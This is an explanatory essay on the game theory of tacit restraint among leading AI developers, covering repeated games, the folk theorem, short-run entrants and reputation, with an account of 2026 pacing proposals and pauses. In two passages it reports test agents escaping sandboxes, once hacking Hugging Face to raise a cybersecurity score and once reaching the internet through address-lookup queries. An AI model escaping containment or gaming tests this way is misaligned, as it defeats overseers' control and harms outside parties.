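# New entrants and tacit restraint among leading AI developers

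## Tacit restraint and the repeated game behind it

Tacit restraint means holding back without a binding agreement, because each party expects the others to respond if it does not. The few companies with the most advanced AI systems might slow down together in this way, even though nobody could sue them for speeding up. It is less clear whether fear of a later response would also restrain newcomers, and whether a few patient developers can hold back together if they have no way to punish newcomers later.

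The frontier is the capability level of the most advanced AI system at a given time. Pacing means limiting how fast the frontier advances so that safety work can keep up, and racing means advancing it as fast as possible. An incumbent is a developer at or near the frontier that expects to stay in the business. An entrant is a company, a government or an open-weight project (one that publishes its trained models for anyone to run and alter) that starts competing after the incumbents have begun to hold back.

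The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The same month, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when profit-maximising AI firms would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. The basic theory is decades older than the AI debate, and economists have used it mainly to study price-fixing.

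### How it differs from a contract, a treaty or a law

When a developer breaks tacit restraint, the only consequence is how the other developers respond. By contrast, a party injured by a breach of contract can sue. A treaty commits governments, which must then bring their own companies into line. A law binds even companies that never agreed to it, and a regulator can penalise those that ignore it.

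Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a study for the European Commission, that tacit collusion need not involve any communication between firms, and suggest that lawyers might better call it tacit coordination. The firms in their study keep prices high at their customers' expense, while AI developers would be slowing down for the sake of safety, but the incentives have the same structure.

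The lack of an explicit agreement also matters legally. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US antitrust provision, depends on an agreement or meeting of minds between competitors, and courts have rejected the view that tacit coordination amounts to a violation. An explicit pact to pause work until developers reach certain safety thresholds carries considerable legal risk. Tacit restraint is therefore easier to square with antitrust law, though it is harder to enforce. Amodei's plan combines a commitment that Anthropic makes alone, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments. He concedes that some useful forms of company coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

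### A single round

In this example, two incumbents must each choose whether to pace or race in the coming round, which could be a year or one generation of models. The invented numbers below show what one developer earns, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The developer paces | 10 | 2 |
| The developer races | 16 | 6 |

If its rival paces, a developer earns 16 by racing and 10 by pacing, and if its rival races, it earns 6 by racing and 2 by pacing. Racing is therefore the best reply, meaning the action that earns the most in the current round, whatever the rival does. Both developers race and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had paced.

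A game with this ordering of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016) adds a condition that economists often impose, that two rounds of joint cooperation must give a player a higher total payoff than one round of cheating and one of being cheated. Here the totals are 20 and 18, so the developers cannot do better by taking turns to race.

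An AI race need not be a dilemma of this kind at the outset. In the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who both develop safely earn 1. Without the danger, both should race. The dilemma appears only once risk builds up over the whole contest. Two safe players expect a total of 59 each, and two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so mutual racing is the worse outcome once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent. The figure of 6 in the table likewise assumes that a joint race does the developers substantial harm, through accidents, lost trust or ruinous spending. A developer that thinks the danger is small would replace the 6 with a higher number and might see no dilemma.

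### Many rounds

Suppose the same two developers face each other repeatedly. Game theorists call each round the stage game and the whole sequence the repeated game. Each developer can respond to what its rival did in earlier rounds, so each has to weigh an immediate gain against its rival's later reaction.

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of the next round relative to this one. A developer with a δ of 0.9 treats 10 next round as worth 9 now. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, gives δ = (1 − ω)/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the rate of time preference, or impatience, and ω is the probability that the current round is the last. A developer that discounts at 10 percent a round and sees a 20 percent chance of the rivalry ending has a δ of about 0.73. If that chance rises to 35 percent, δ falls to 0.59, so a firm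 can give future rounds little weight simply because it may not be around for them.

The simplest way to link the rounds is a trigger strategy: cooperate until someone defects, then punish. In its harshest form a developer paces until anyone races, and from then on races for ever. If both developers follow it, the one thinking about a breach compares two streams of earnings:

- Keep pacing: 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)
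- Race now: 16 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 16 + 6δ/(1 − δ)

Multiply both by (1 − δ), and pacing pays at least as well when 10 ≥ 16(1 − δ) + 6δ. Rearranged, the condition is

δ ≥ (16 − 10)/(16 − 6) = 0.6.

A developer that breaches gains an extra 6 once and loses 4 in every later round. At a δ of 0.5, those later losses are worth only 4 today, so the developer races. At 0.6 they are worth exactly 6, the same as the gain. At 0.9 they are worth 36, so the developer keeps to the restraint.

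The threat is credible because a developer that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. The punishment can be temporary. With a δ of 0.8, three rounds of racing followed by a return to pacing are enough to cancel the gain from defecting.

The same formula gives very different thresholds when the payoffs change. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment that pairs people with AI players, each player gets 30 if both cooperate and 17 if both defect, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 37. Cheating gains a player only 7 in that round, so a discount factor of 0.35 is enough to sustain cooperation.

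### The folk theorem and its assumptions

The general result, called the folk theorem, is that sufficiently patient players can sustain many outcomes in a repeated game, including cooperation. Players sustain an outcome when it is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from its strategy while the others keep to theirs.

*A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) covers the case in the example. If an outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the single round, patient players can sustain it by threatening to fall back on that equilibrium. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) goes further and shows that two patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the other could force on it. With three or more players, the theorem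 needs an extra condition that lets the group punish one member and reward those who do the punishing.

The theorem assumes that the same players return each round. A trigger strategy works on a developer that will still be competing next round and cares what it earns then.

It also assumes that players see breaches. If a developer could race in secret for two rounds before its rival noticed, it would collect 16 twice, and the threshold in the base example would rise from 0.6 to about 0.77. With three hidden rounds, it would be about 0.84. This problem arises in AI because companies run models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh include such a lag in their model and find that a longer one makes pacing harder to sustain, because a cheating firm can open a larger lead before its rival responds. Firms don't have to observe a breach directly; Ivaldi and colleagues stress that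 what matters is what firms can infer from the data they have. When the data are noisy, though, firms sometimes punish a rival for what was only bad luck. AI developers could make the same mistake if a rival advanced because of a good research idea and they took its progress for a breach.

Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for punishing a breach. Retaliation must be severe enough to deter the breach, and the other parties must find it in their interest to carry it out. The first condition can fail if there is too little time to retaliate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which deals with restraint between the United States and China, concludes that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance. If a breach could win the whole contest before anyone reacted, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it.

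Finally, there must be no last round that everyone knows about. In a known last round, neither developer can be punished later for racing, so both race. Restraint in the second-to-last round therefore brings no benefit, so they race there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, distinguishes this from a game with a constant chance of ending, where the expected time remaining stays the same and cooperation can survive. Incumbents who only suspect that the rivalry will end some day can still restrain each other. If they all expect it to end by a fixed date, or at a particular level of capability, restraint may break down well before then.

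### Possible is not likely

Meeting the threshold makes restraint one equilibrium among many. Racing in every round is another, at any discount factor, because a developer that expects its rival to race every time does best by racing too. Rasmusen writes that cooperation for ever is an equilibrium, but "so is practically anything else". In the 1992 paper, Rasmusen argues that modellers must give further reasons why the equilibrium they favour would come about, because its existence proves very little.

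Laboratory evidence supports the caution. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers on prisoner's dilemmas, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. In the repeated games, chance decided after each round whether play continued. In the opening round of subjects' seventh game, 49 percent cooperated where the payoffs and discount factor allowed cooperation as an equilibrium, against 14 percent where they did not. The theory therefore has some predictive power, but about half of the players defected even when cooperation could have held. The gap grew with experience. In subjects' first game the figures were 51 and 34 percent, which is arguably the better comparison for AI developers, who have had no practice races.

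Part of the explanation is that the threshold of 0.6 ignores the payoff of 2 that a developer earns when it paces alone. This payoff matters only to a developer that isn't certain its rival will pace. Dal Bó and Fréchette report very little cooperation in a game where the loss from cooperating alone was eight times each player's gain from joint cooperation, although cooperation was an equilibrium there. Under a stricter test that they also use, a player must be willing to cooperate even if it thinks the other is equally likely to follow the trigger strategy or to always defect. In the base example, this requires a discount factor of about 0.71. A developer with a δ of 0.65 clears the basic threshold but should pace only if it sees at least a 74 percent chance that its rival is playing the trigger strategy. At a δ of 0.9, a 12 percent chance is enough. Even the stricter test predicts only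 part of what subjects did.

### The assumption that entry breaks

Entry breaks the assumption that the same players will meet again, and it also weakens the threat of punishment. Ivaldi and colleagues describe this effect among incumbents in a market for ordinary goods. The prospect of entry does not change the immediate gain from cheating, but it reduces what a cheating firm stands to lose, because an entrant will lower the incumbents' future profits even if none of them cheats.

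They wrote about prices, so applying the point to AI developers is an inference, but the base example shows how the prospect of entry could remove the incumbents' reason to hold back before any entrant has appeared. Suppose that in each future round there is a probability μ that an entrant appears and races, leaving both incumbents with 6 whether or not they had paced. A breach still gains 6 today, but it now loses an average of only 4(1 − μ) in each later round, so the threshold becomes 6/(10 − 4μ). The threshold is 0.6 with no entry and 0.75 with an even chance of entry. As entry becomes certain, it approaches 1, a level no real developer reaches.

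An entrant that means to stay could in principle join in the restraint, though simply having more firms makes this harder. In the pricing model of Ivaldi and colleagues, going from two firms to three raises the required discount factor from one half to two thirds. An entrant is more troublesome if it is what game theorists call a short-run player, which cares only about the current round. A long-run player takes part in every round and values the later ones. A short-run player chooses 16 over 10 and races, whatever is threatened for later rounds. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) observe in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* that when a long-run player faces a succession of short-run players in a prisoner's dilemma where both sides choose at once, the short-run players cheat in every round, so the long-run player does too.

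## The slowdown proposed in 2026 and the developers outside it

A slowdown is tacit restraint only if the developer would have gone faster if not for the response it expected from its rivals. A developer that slows down because its own model failed a safety test, or because a government ordered it to wait, is not showing tacit restraint. AI companies slowed parts of their work several times in 2026, but almost none of this fits the definition.

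### The July letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, until development moves too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and found that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, rather than a pause.

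The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day and 1,324 by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The launch-day copy in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, which leaves 18 from all other employers combined. Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety all signed. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

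The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explicitly compared the situation to game theory. In the earlier example, a developer that slows down alone earns only 2. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies could just stop. They could, but each would earn only 2 unless the others followed. The letter is evidence that tacit restraint was not working in July, because its signatories knew the companies from inside and did not think that fear of a rival's response was holding anyone back.

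### Models held back and training paused

The US government had already forced some delays. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so OpenAI had to postpone the general release and offer the model in limited tiers.

OpenAI decided on its summer holds by itself. In July it disclosed that AI agents under test had broken out of a sealed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. "Critical" is its label for a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The company slowed work on Astra until it had suitable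 safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported at the time.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face attack and the Astra findings as its reasons and did not mention a shortage of compute. It estimated that monitoring, one of the new safeguards, added roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the activity it covered.

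These steps took time and money, so they were more than statements. They also followed a rule that OpenAI had set for itself in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. That rule does not depend on what Anthropic or Google does, so a company with no rivals would have had the same reasons to stop.

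Another line in the same framework does depend on rivals. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line when it appeared. The clause works somewhat like a trigger strategy, since OpenAI keeps its safeguards while others keep theirs and may relax them if someone does not. A newcomer that reached the frontier could trigger it as easily as an established rival. But OpenAI was tightening its requirements in August 2026, so the clause does not explain the pause.

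Outsiders had other explanations. TechSpot noted that the August announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. In China, 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that some internet users suspected marketing, while others wondered whether a safety pause could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Nobody outside OpenAI could easily tell a safety pause from a failed run. The marketing theory is less convincing because delaying its largest run was a poor way for OpenAI to please its investors, who were unhappy that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. Its operating loss had also reportedly grown, from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second.

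If the pause had been part of a tacit arrangement, Anthropic should have slowed down at about the same time and for a related reason. One article, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic did slow some of its work by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, freezing the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and pausing non-essential training. The article cites no source, and it presents the changes as a remedy for Anthropic's own test escapes, which would make them a second safety decision by a single company.

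### Amodei's essay and the replies

In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, state lawmakers called on all frontier laboratories to jointly negotiate and set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Five days later an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that the company was acting irresponsibly.

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

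He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are far more informative, and he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and that outside evaluators confirm that they had.

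The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.
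2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Evaluators inside a company could make tacit restraint easier, because they might notice a breach months before the public saw a new model. But the first step doesn't limit speed, so a company that expected its rivals to race could make the same promise and keep racing. The limits on speed come in the second step, which calls for open coordination among companies, with government help where antitrust law stands in the way. Amodei, like the New York lawmakers, was proposing a replacement for tacit restraint.

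Three rival leaders replied almost at once, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Altman pledged to adopt independent evaluators with the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but said the details needed working through.

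Only Altman, of the three, committed his company to do anything, and his commitment covered only the first step. Musk agreed more broadly but promised nothing. Hassabis endorsed a direction but did not say how far Google would go. None of them specified a pace or named a model that would be delayed because of the essay. OpenAI has separately offered to build voluntary standards with other frontier laboratories, with or without government support, and to argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop. That goes further than Altman's first reply, but it is still an offer to negotiate.

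Altman's pledge comes closest to reciprocity in these months, since one company offered access and a competitor matched it within about a day. Amodei's theory explains this better than the threat of punishment does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which good practice spreads because job candidates, customers and the press reward it. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and finds that other companies then become more interested in those practices. No company in this account races in retaliation. A company that copies a practice to attract staff has a reason to stop once it loses more from the practice than it gains from the staff, and it would probably lose far more from a real limit on speed than from letting in evaluators.

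### What was held back and what came out

On 20 September, eight days after the essay, another OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment. The agent had no permission to use the internet, but it found it could send queries to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models until it had closed the gap and tested the system again. The pause was OpenAI's second in less than three months, and the escape was the first it had reported since tightening security in August.

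OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The pause and the shelving came soon after the September proposals, but the timing doesn't show that the proposals caused them. OpenAI attributed the pause to a gap in its network controls, and it had already paused once over security in July, well before Amodei's essay. Shelving the model is evidence of tacit restraint only if OpenAI did it because of how it expected its rivals to respond.

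New models continued to appear in November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Two releases are too few to establish how fast the frontier was moving, or how fast it would have moved without the pauses.

According to 刘, Altman said in August that the pause would delay later releases but not the next one, so its full effect may come after November. Even so, anyone who claims that the leading developers have begun to pace the frontier together has to explain why the two companies most publicly in favour of pacing both released new models in November.

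Amodei's second essay, from November, suggests that he no longer expected company coordination to be enough. In September, his second step was for companies to coordinate, with government help for the legally difficult parts. His November summary has democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, and most of the essay outlines legislation. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He also reports that Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators and taken other first steps. Because none of these steps depends on a rival doing the same, they are more durable than tacit restraint, which a rival's breach could end. But they also give the rival no extra reason to hold back.

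### The developers outside

Meta had built AI models for years, but according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, it reached the frontier only in October, months after its competitors had begun talking about slowing down. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) describes the launch of Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's own figures put its Muse models ahead of GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 in key areas including coding and memory. Vals, an independent testing company, ranked Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks, the field in which OpenAI had slowed Astra. The ranking does not prove that Wonder is as dangerous as OpenAI feared Astra might be, but a developer that had rejected coordination was now among the leaders in the capability that had most worried OpenAI. Meta also released an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, in October.

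Zuckerberg opposes a coordinated slowdown. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, Zuckerberg attacked rival laboratories for discourse he called "overwhelmingly filled with doom". ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he replied to the September proposals on social media, writing that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if they do harm. Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months for safety and security without asking anyone else to wait first. He rejected a coordinated slowdown again when Wonder came out.

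Zuckerberg is denying that there is a dilemma. In the example game, a developer that races while its rival paces earns 16, compared with 10 if it paces too. If the prospect of lawsuits cut the 16 to less than 10, each developer would pace as long as its rival did, even without the threat that its rival would race later. So he could be right, but only if liability is large enough and companies expect to pay it. That is harder to believe for the disasters Amodei describes, where the damage could exceed what any company owns. The delay to the Muse agent shows that Meta will sometimes wait for its own reasons, but not that it will wait for the industry's sake, which Zuckerberg says it should not have to do.

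Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shares this view and has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia sells chips to competing developers, so its interest in speed does not depend on which of them comes out ahead.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July. Willison lists K3's design of a chip to run a small model built on K3's architecture among the signs that AI has begun to speed up AI development. The July letter was about this kind of work. Even if Moonshot joined a slowdown, other people would still have K3, because nobody can recall published weights. The first objection from the letter's critics concerned the Chinese laboratories, and the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American companies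 slowed down. The signatories had partly conceded this point by writing that no country would slow down alone.

Other companies have backed measures that would make entry easier. Four days before the pacing letter, Microsoft organised a public defence of open-weight models, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and can help a follower catch up. OpenAI signed later, so it has backed both a call for tools to slow the frontier and a defence of methods that help newcomers reach it. Those positions are compatible if OpenAI thinks that open models will stay well behind or that government tools will cover them too, but they are hard to reconcile with restraint that nobody enforces. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

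Some senior people at AI startups support pacing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, is the first name on the launch-day list, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence also signed. Both signed as individuals, which doesn't commit their companies, but their signatures show that newcomers can be concerned about the danger.

Governments with their own AI programmes enter Amodei's plan only at the third step. In November he described that step as American coordination with China on safety while the United States maintains export controls. He also insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This condition limits how far Anthropic is willing to slow down, because the closer a Chinese developer comes to the frontier, the less Anthropic can delay without breaking it. OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals with weaker safeguards has a similar effect. In both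 cases, an outsider could make the incumbents speed up just by catching up, even if the incumbents still trusted one another.

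## What short-lived players change in a repeated game

A lone incumbent that faces a succession of short-run entrants has no reason to hold back. Two incumbents might still restrain themselves even if every entrant races, because each can punish the other later, although neither can punish the entrant. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out in general what long-run players can sustain alongside short-run ones. Their theorem is not about AI developers, so applying it to incumbents and entrants is an inference.

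### The folk theorem with short-run players

The ordinary folk theorem depends on which outcomes are feasible and on the worst payoff the others can force on each player. Short-run players change both, because they always choose a best reply to what they expect the others to do in the current round.

Fudenberg and colleagues find the feasible outcomes by first discarding every combination of actions in which a short-run player could have earned more that round with a different action. The feasible payoffs are what the long-run players earn in the remaining combinations, plus averages of those payoffs, which the players can reach by letting a public random draw decide what to play. If the entrant always earns more by racing, every outcome in which it paces is ruled out, even if the incumbents would prefer one.

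Punishments become milder for the same reason. A short-run player will not hurt itself to hurt someone else. In one of the paper's examples, the short-run player has an option that would hold the long-run player to −2. It never uses that option, which would earn it −1, because another option earns it 2 whatever the long-run player does. The harshest punishment it will use holds the long-run player to 0, and it chooses that punishment only if it expects the long-run player, at least half the time, to take an action that lowers its own payoff. The long-run player averages −0.5 or less while the punishment lasts, and accepts this only because better rounds follow.

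With these changes, the theorem still holds. At any discount factor, every equilibrium gives the long-run players payoffs in the reduced set, and gives each of them at least its revised worst. If they are patient enough, they can sustain any payoffs in that set that give each of them more than its revised worst. The result assumes that players can check the probabilities with which others choose their actions. With several long-run players, it also needs a condition like the ordinary theorem's, so that the group can single out one member for punishment.

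In the strategy the proof describes, the long-run players begin with the agreed actions. If one of them departs from these actions, the others hold it to its worst payoff for a fixed number of rounds. After that, the culprit permanently earns less than it did before its breach. As a reward for punishing, each of the others earns a little more than it would have as the culprit. Everybody ignores departures by short-run players.

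In the strategies that support the theorem, an incumbent responds to the other incumbents and ignores the entrant. This matters for AI developers because if incumbents treated an entrant's racing as a breach of their own restraint, any newcomer could set off a race between them. OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals with weaker safeguards, by contrast, makes no exception for newcomers.

### When others see only what a player did

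Players see what a rival did, but they can rarely check how likely it was to do something else. In an ordinary repeated game, this doesn't change what patient players can sustain, but with short-run players it can permanently lower what a long-run player earns. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with the game below. The long-run player chooses the row, the short-run player chooses the column, and the long-run player's payoff is listed first.

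| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| Down | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

The short-run player's choice depends on how likely it thinks Down is. Below a probability of one half it prefers Middle, from one half up to 100/101 it prefers Left, and above that it prefers Right. The long-run player does best by choosing Down half the time, which is just enough to make Left a best reply. It earns 4 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 3.

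A patient long-run player can earn that 3 in equilibrium if others can check the odds, but if they see only which row it chose, it can never earn more than 2, at any discount factor. Against Left, Up gives it 4 and Down gives it 2, so a player whose odds nobody could check would always choose Up unless doing so made later rounds worse for it. For it to be willing to choose Down as well, that later loss must exactly cancel the extra 2 from Up. Over the whole game it therefore earns no more than it would by choosing Down, which gives it at most 2.

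Greater patience does not reduce the loss, which disappears only for a player that weights all rounds equally. An AI incumbent could face this problem if it wanted newcomers to believe that it responded to some of them and not others, since they could see whether it had responded to the last one but not how it had decided. Two incumbents that only want to pace themselves have no need to randomise.

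### A new entrant in every round

In the base example, the two incumbents earn 10 each if both pace and 6 each if both race, and one that races while the other paces earns 16. Now suppose a new entrant arrives in every round, races and leaves. Its entry reduces the payoff of each incumbent that paced by L, through lost customers, lost staff or a less safe world, but doesn't change the payoff of an incumbent that raced. Racing is the entrant's best reply whatever the incumbents do.

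Joint pacing now earns each incumbent 10 − L a round. An incumbent that breaches still earns 16 once and 6 in every later round, so pacing pays at least as well when

10 − L ≥ 16(1 − δ) + 6δ, which gives δ ≥ (6 + L)/10.

The last column below applies Dal Bó and Fréchette's stricter test, which allows for doubt about what the other incumbent will do. In this game, the test requires δ ≥ (10 + 2L)/(14 + L).

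| L | Earnings from joint pacing | Required discount factor | Required under the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 6 | none is enough | none is enough |

At L = 4, pacing together earns no more than racing together, so no amount of patience makes joint pacing worthwhile. The theorem gives the same limit. A rival that races can hold an incumbent to a payoff of 6, and the long-run players can sustain only outcomes that give each of them more than that.

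Even small losses make the incumbents' restraint much more fragile. With no entrant, an incumbent that discounts at 10 percent a round can keep pacing even if each round has a 34 percent chance of being the last. With L = 2 it can tolerate only a 12 percent chance, and with L = 3 only 1 percent.

The incumbents can keep pacing while an entrant races if they still prefer joint pacing to joint racing and each cares enough about the other's response. Only the extra loss from having paced matters. If the entrant takes L from an incumbent that paces and K from one that races, the required discount factor is (6 + L − K)/10, which stays at 0.6 when the two losses are equal. A strong entrant could therefore take a large share of the market without giving the incumbents any new reason to race, provided that racing would not have protected them. Several weak entrants could do more damage to restraint,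 since two that each take 2 from a pacing incumbent have the same effect as one that takes 4.

When L exceeds 2, the incumbents would earn more by taking turns to race than by pacing together. Over two rounds, each would earn 16 when racing and 2 − L when pacing, a total of 18 − L, compared with 20 − 2L from joint pacing. Sufficiently patient incumbents could sustain this arrangement until L reached 6. It would do little for safety, because one of them would be racing in every round.

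Restraint is also hard to sustain if everybody knows that L will keep growing on a fixed schedule, perhaps because each entrant builds on what earlier ones published. Once L passes 6, even taking turns earns less than racing, so both incumbents race from then on, and restraint unravels backwards from that point as it does from a known last round. The incumbents could therefore start racing while entrants were still doing them very little harm. Uncertainty about the schedule would make this unravelling less certain.

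Even if the incumbents' restraint lasts, it slows the frontier only while entrants are behind. The entrant in this example races in every round, so if it is already level with the incumbents, the frontier advances at the entrant's speed.

### Reputation as a way to deter entrants

The entrant in that example races because nothing the incumbents can do would make pacing the better choice for it in its own round. Economists have long studied a different case, in which an established firm can hurt a newcomer on arrival. The standard example is Selten's chain-store game, in which a monopolist faces a series of possible entrants, each with one chance to enter its market. If an entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the monopolist earns a, where a > 1. If it enters and the monopolist accommodates it, the entrant earns b, where 0 < b < 1, and the monopolist earns 0. If the monopolist fights, for example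 by cutting prices sharply, the entrant gets b − 1, which is a loss, and the monopolist loses 1.

A monopolist facing a series of entrants accommodates the last one because it has no later entrants to deter. The second-to-last entrant can work this out, and so can every entrant before it, so all of them enter and the monopolist never fights. Economists call this the chain-store paradox, because one might expect the monopolist to fight early entrants to deter later ones.

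Kreps and Wilson (1982) proved in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a small doubt is enough to reverse the result. Suppose entrants see some chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. An ordinary monopolist then has a reason to imitate one that does, because accommodating a single entrant would reveal its type and all the rest would enter. Entrants foresee this and stay out as long as they put that chance above bⁿ, where n is the number of entrants still to come. With b at 0.5, a chance of one in a thousand keeps them out while more than ten remain. With b at 0.9, more than 65 must remain, so a lucrative market is much harder to defend by reputation. The monopolist must also be patient, since an ordinary one accommodates the first entrant if its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1).

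Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result independently. In their model, a reputation is worth more to a firm that is more patient or has more markets to protect. They also calculate a limit on how many entrants the firm would have to fight. Suppose entrants can earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as they would by entering unopposed, and the firm fights every one that enters. If entrants initially see a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm always fights, at most four will ever enter, however many markets the firm has. With a one-in-a-million chance, the limit is nine.

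Both results depend on exactly what the entrants suspect. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a more general version that is also far more definite than the folk theorem. A long-run player's Stackelberg action is the one it would most like to commit to. If short-run players see any chance that the long-run player is a type that always takes this action, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient long-run player earns at least nearly as much as if it had committed to it.

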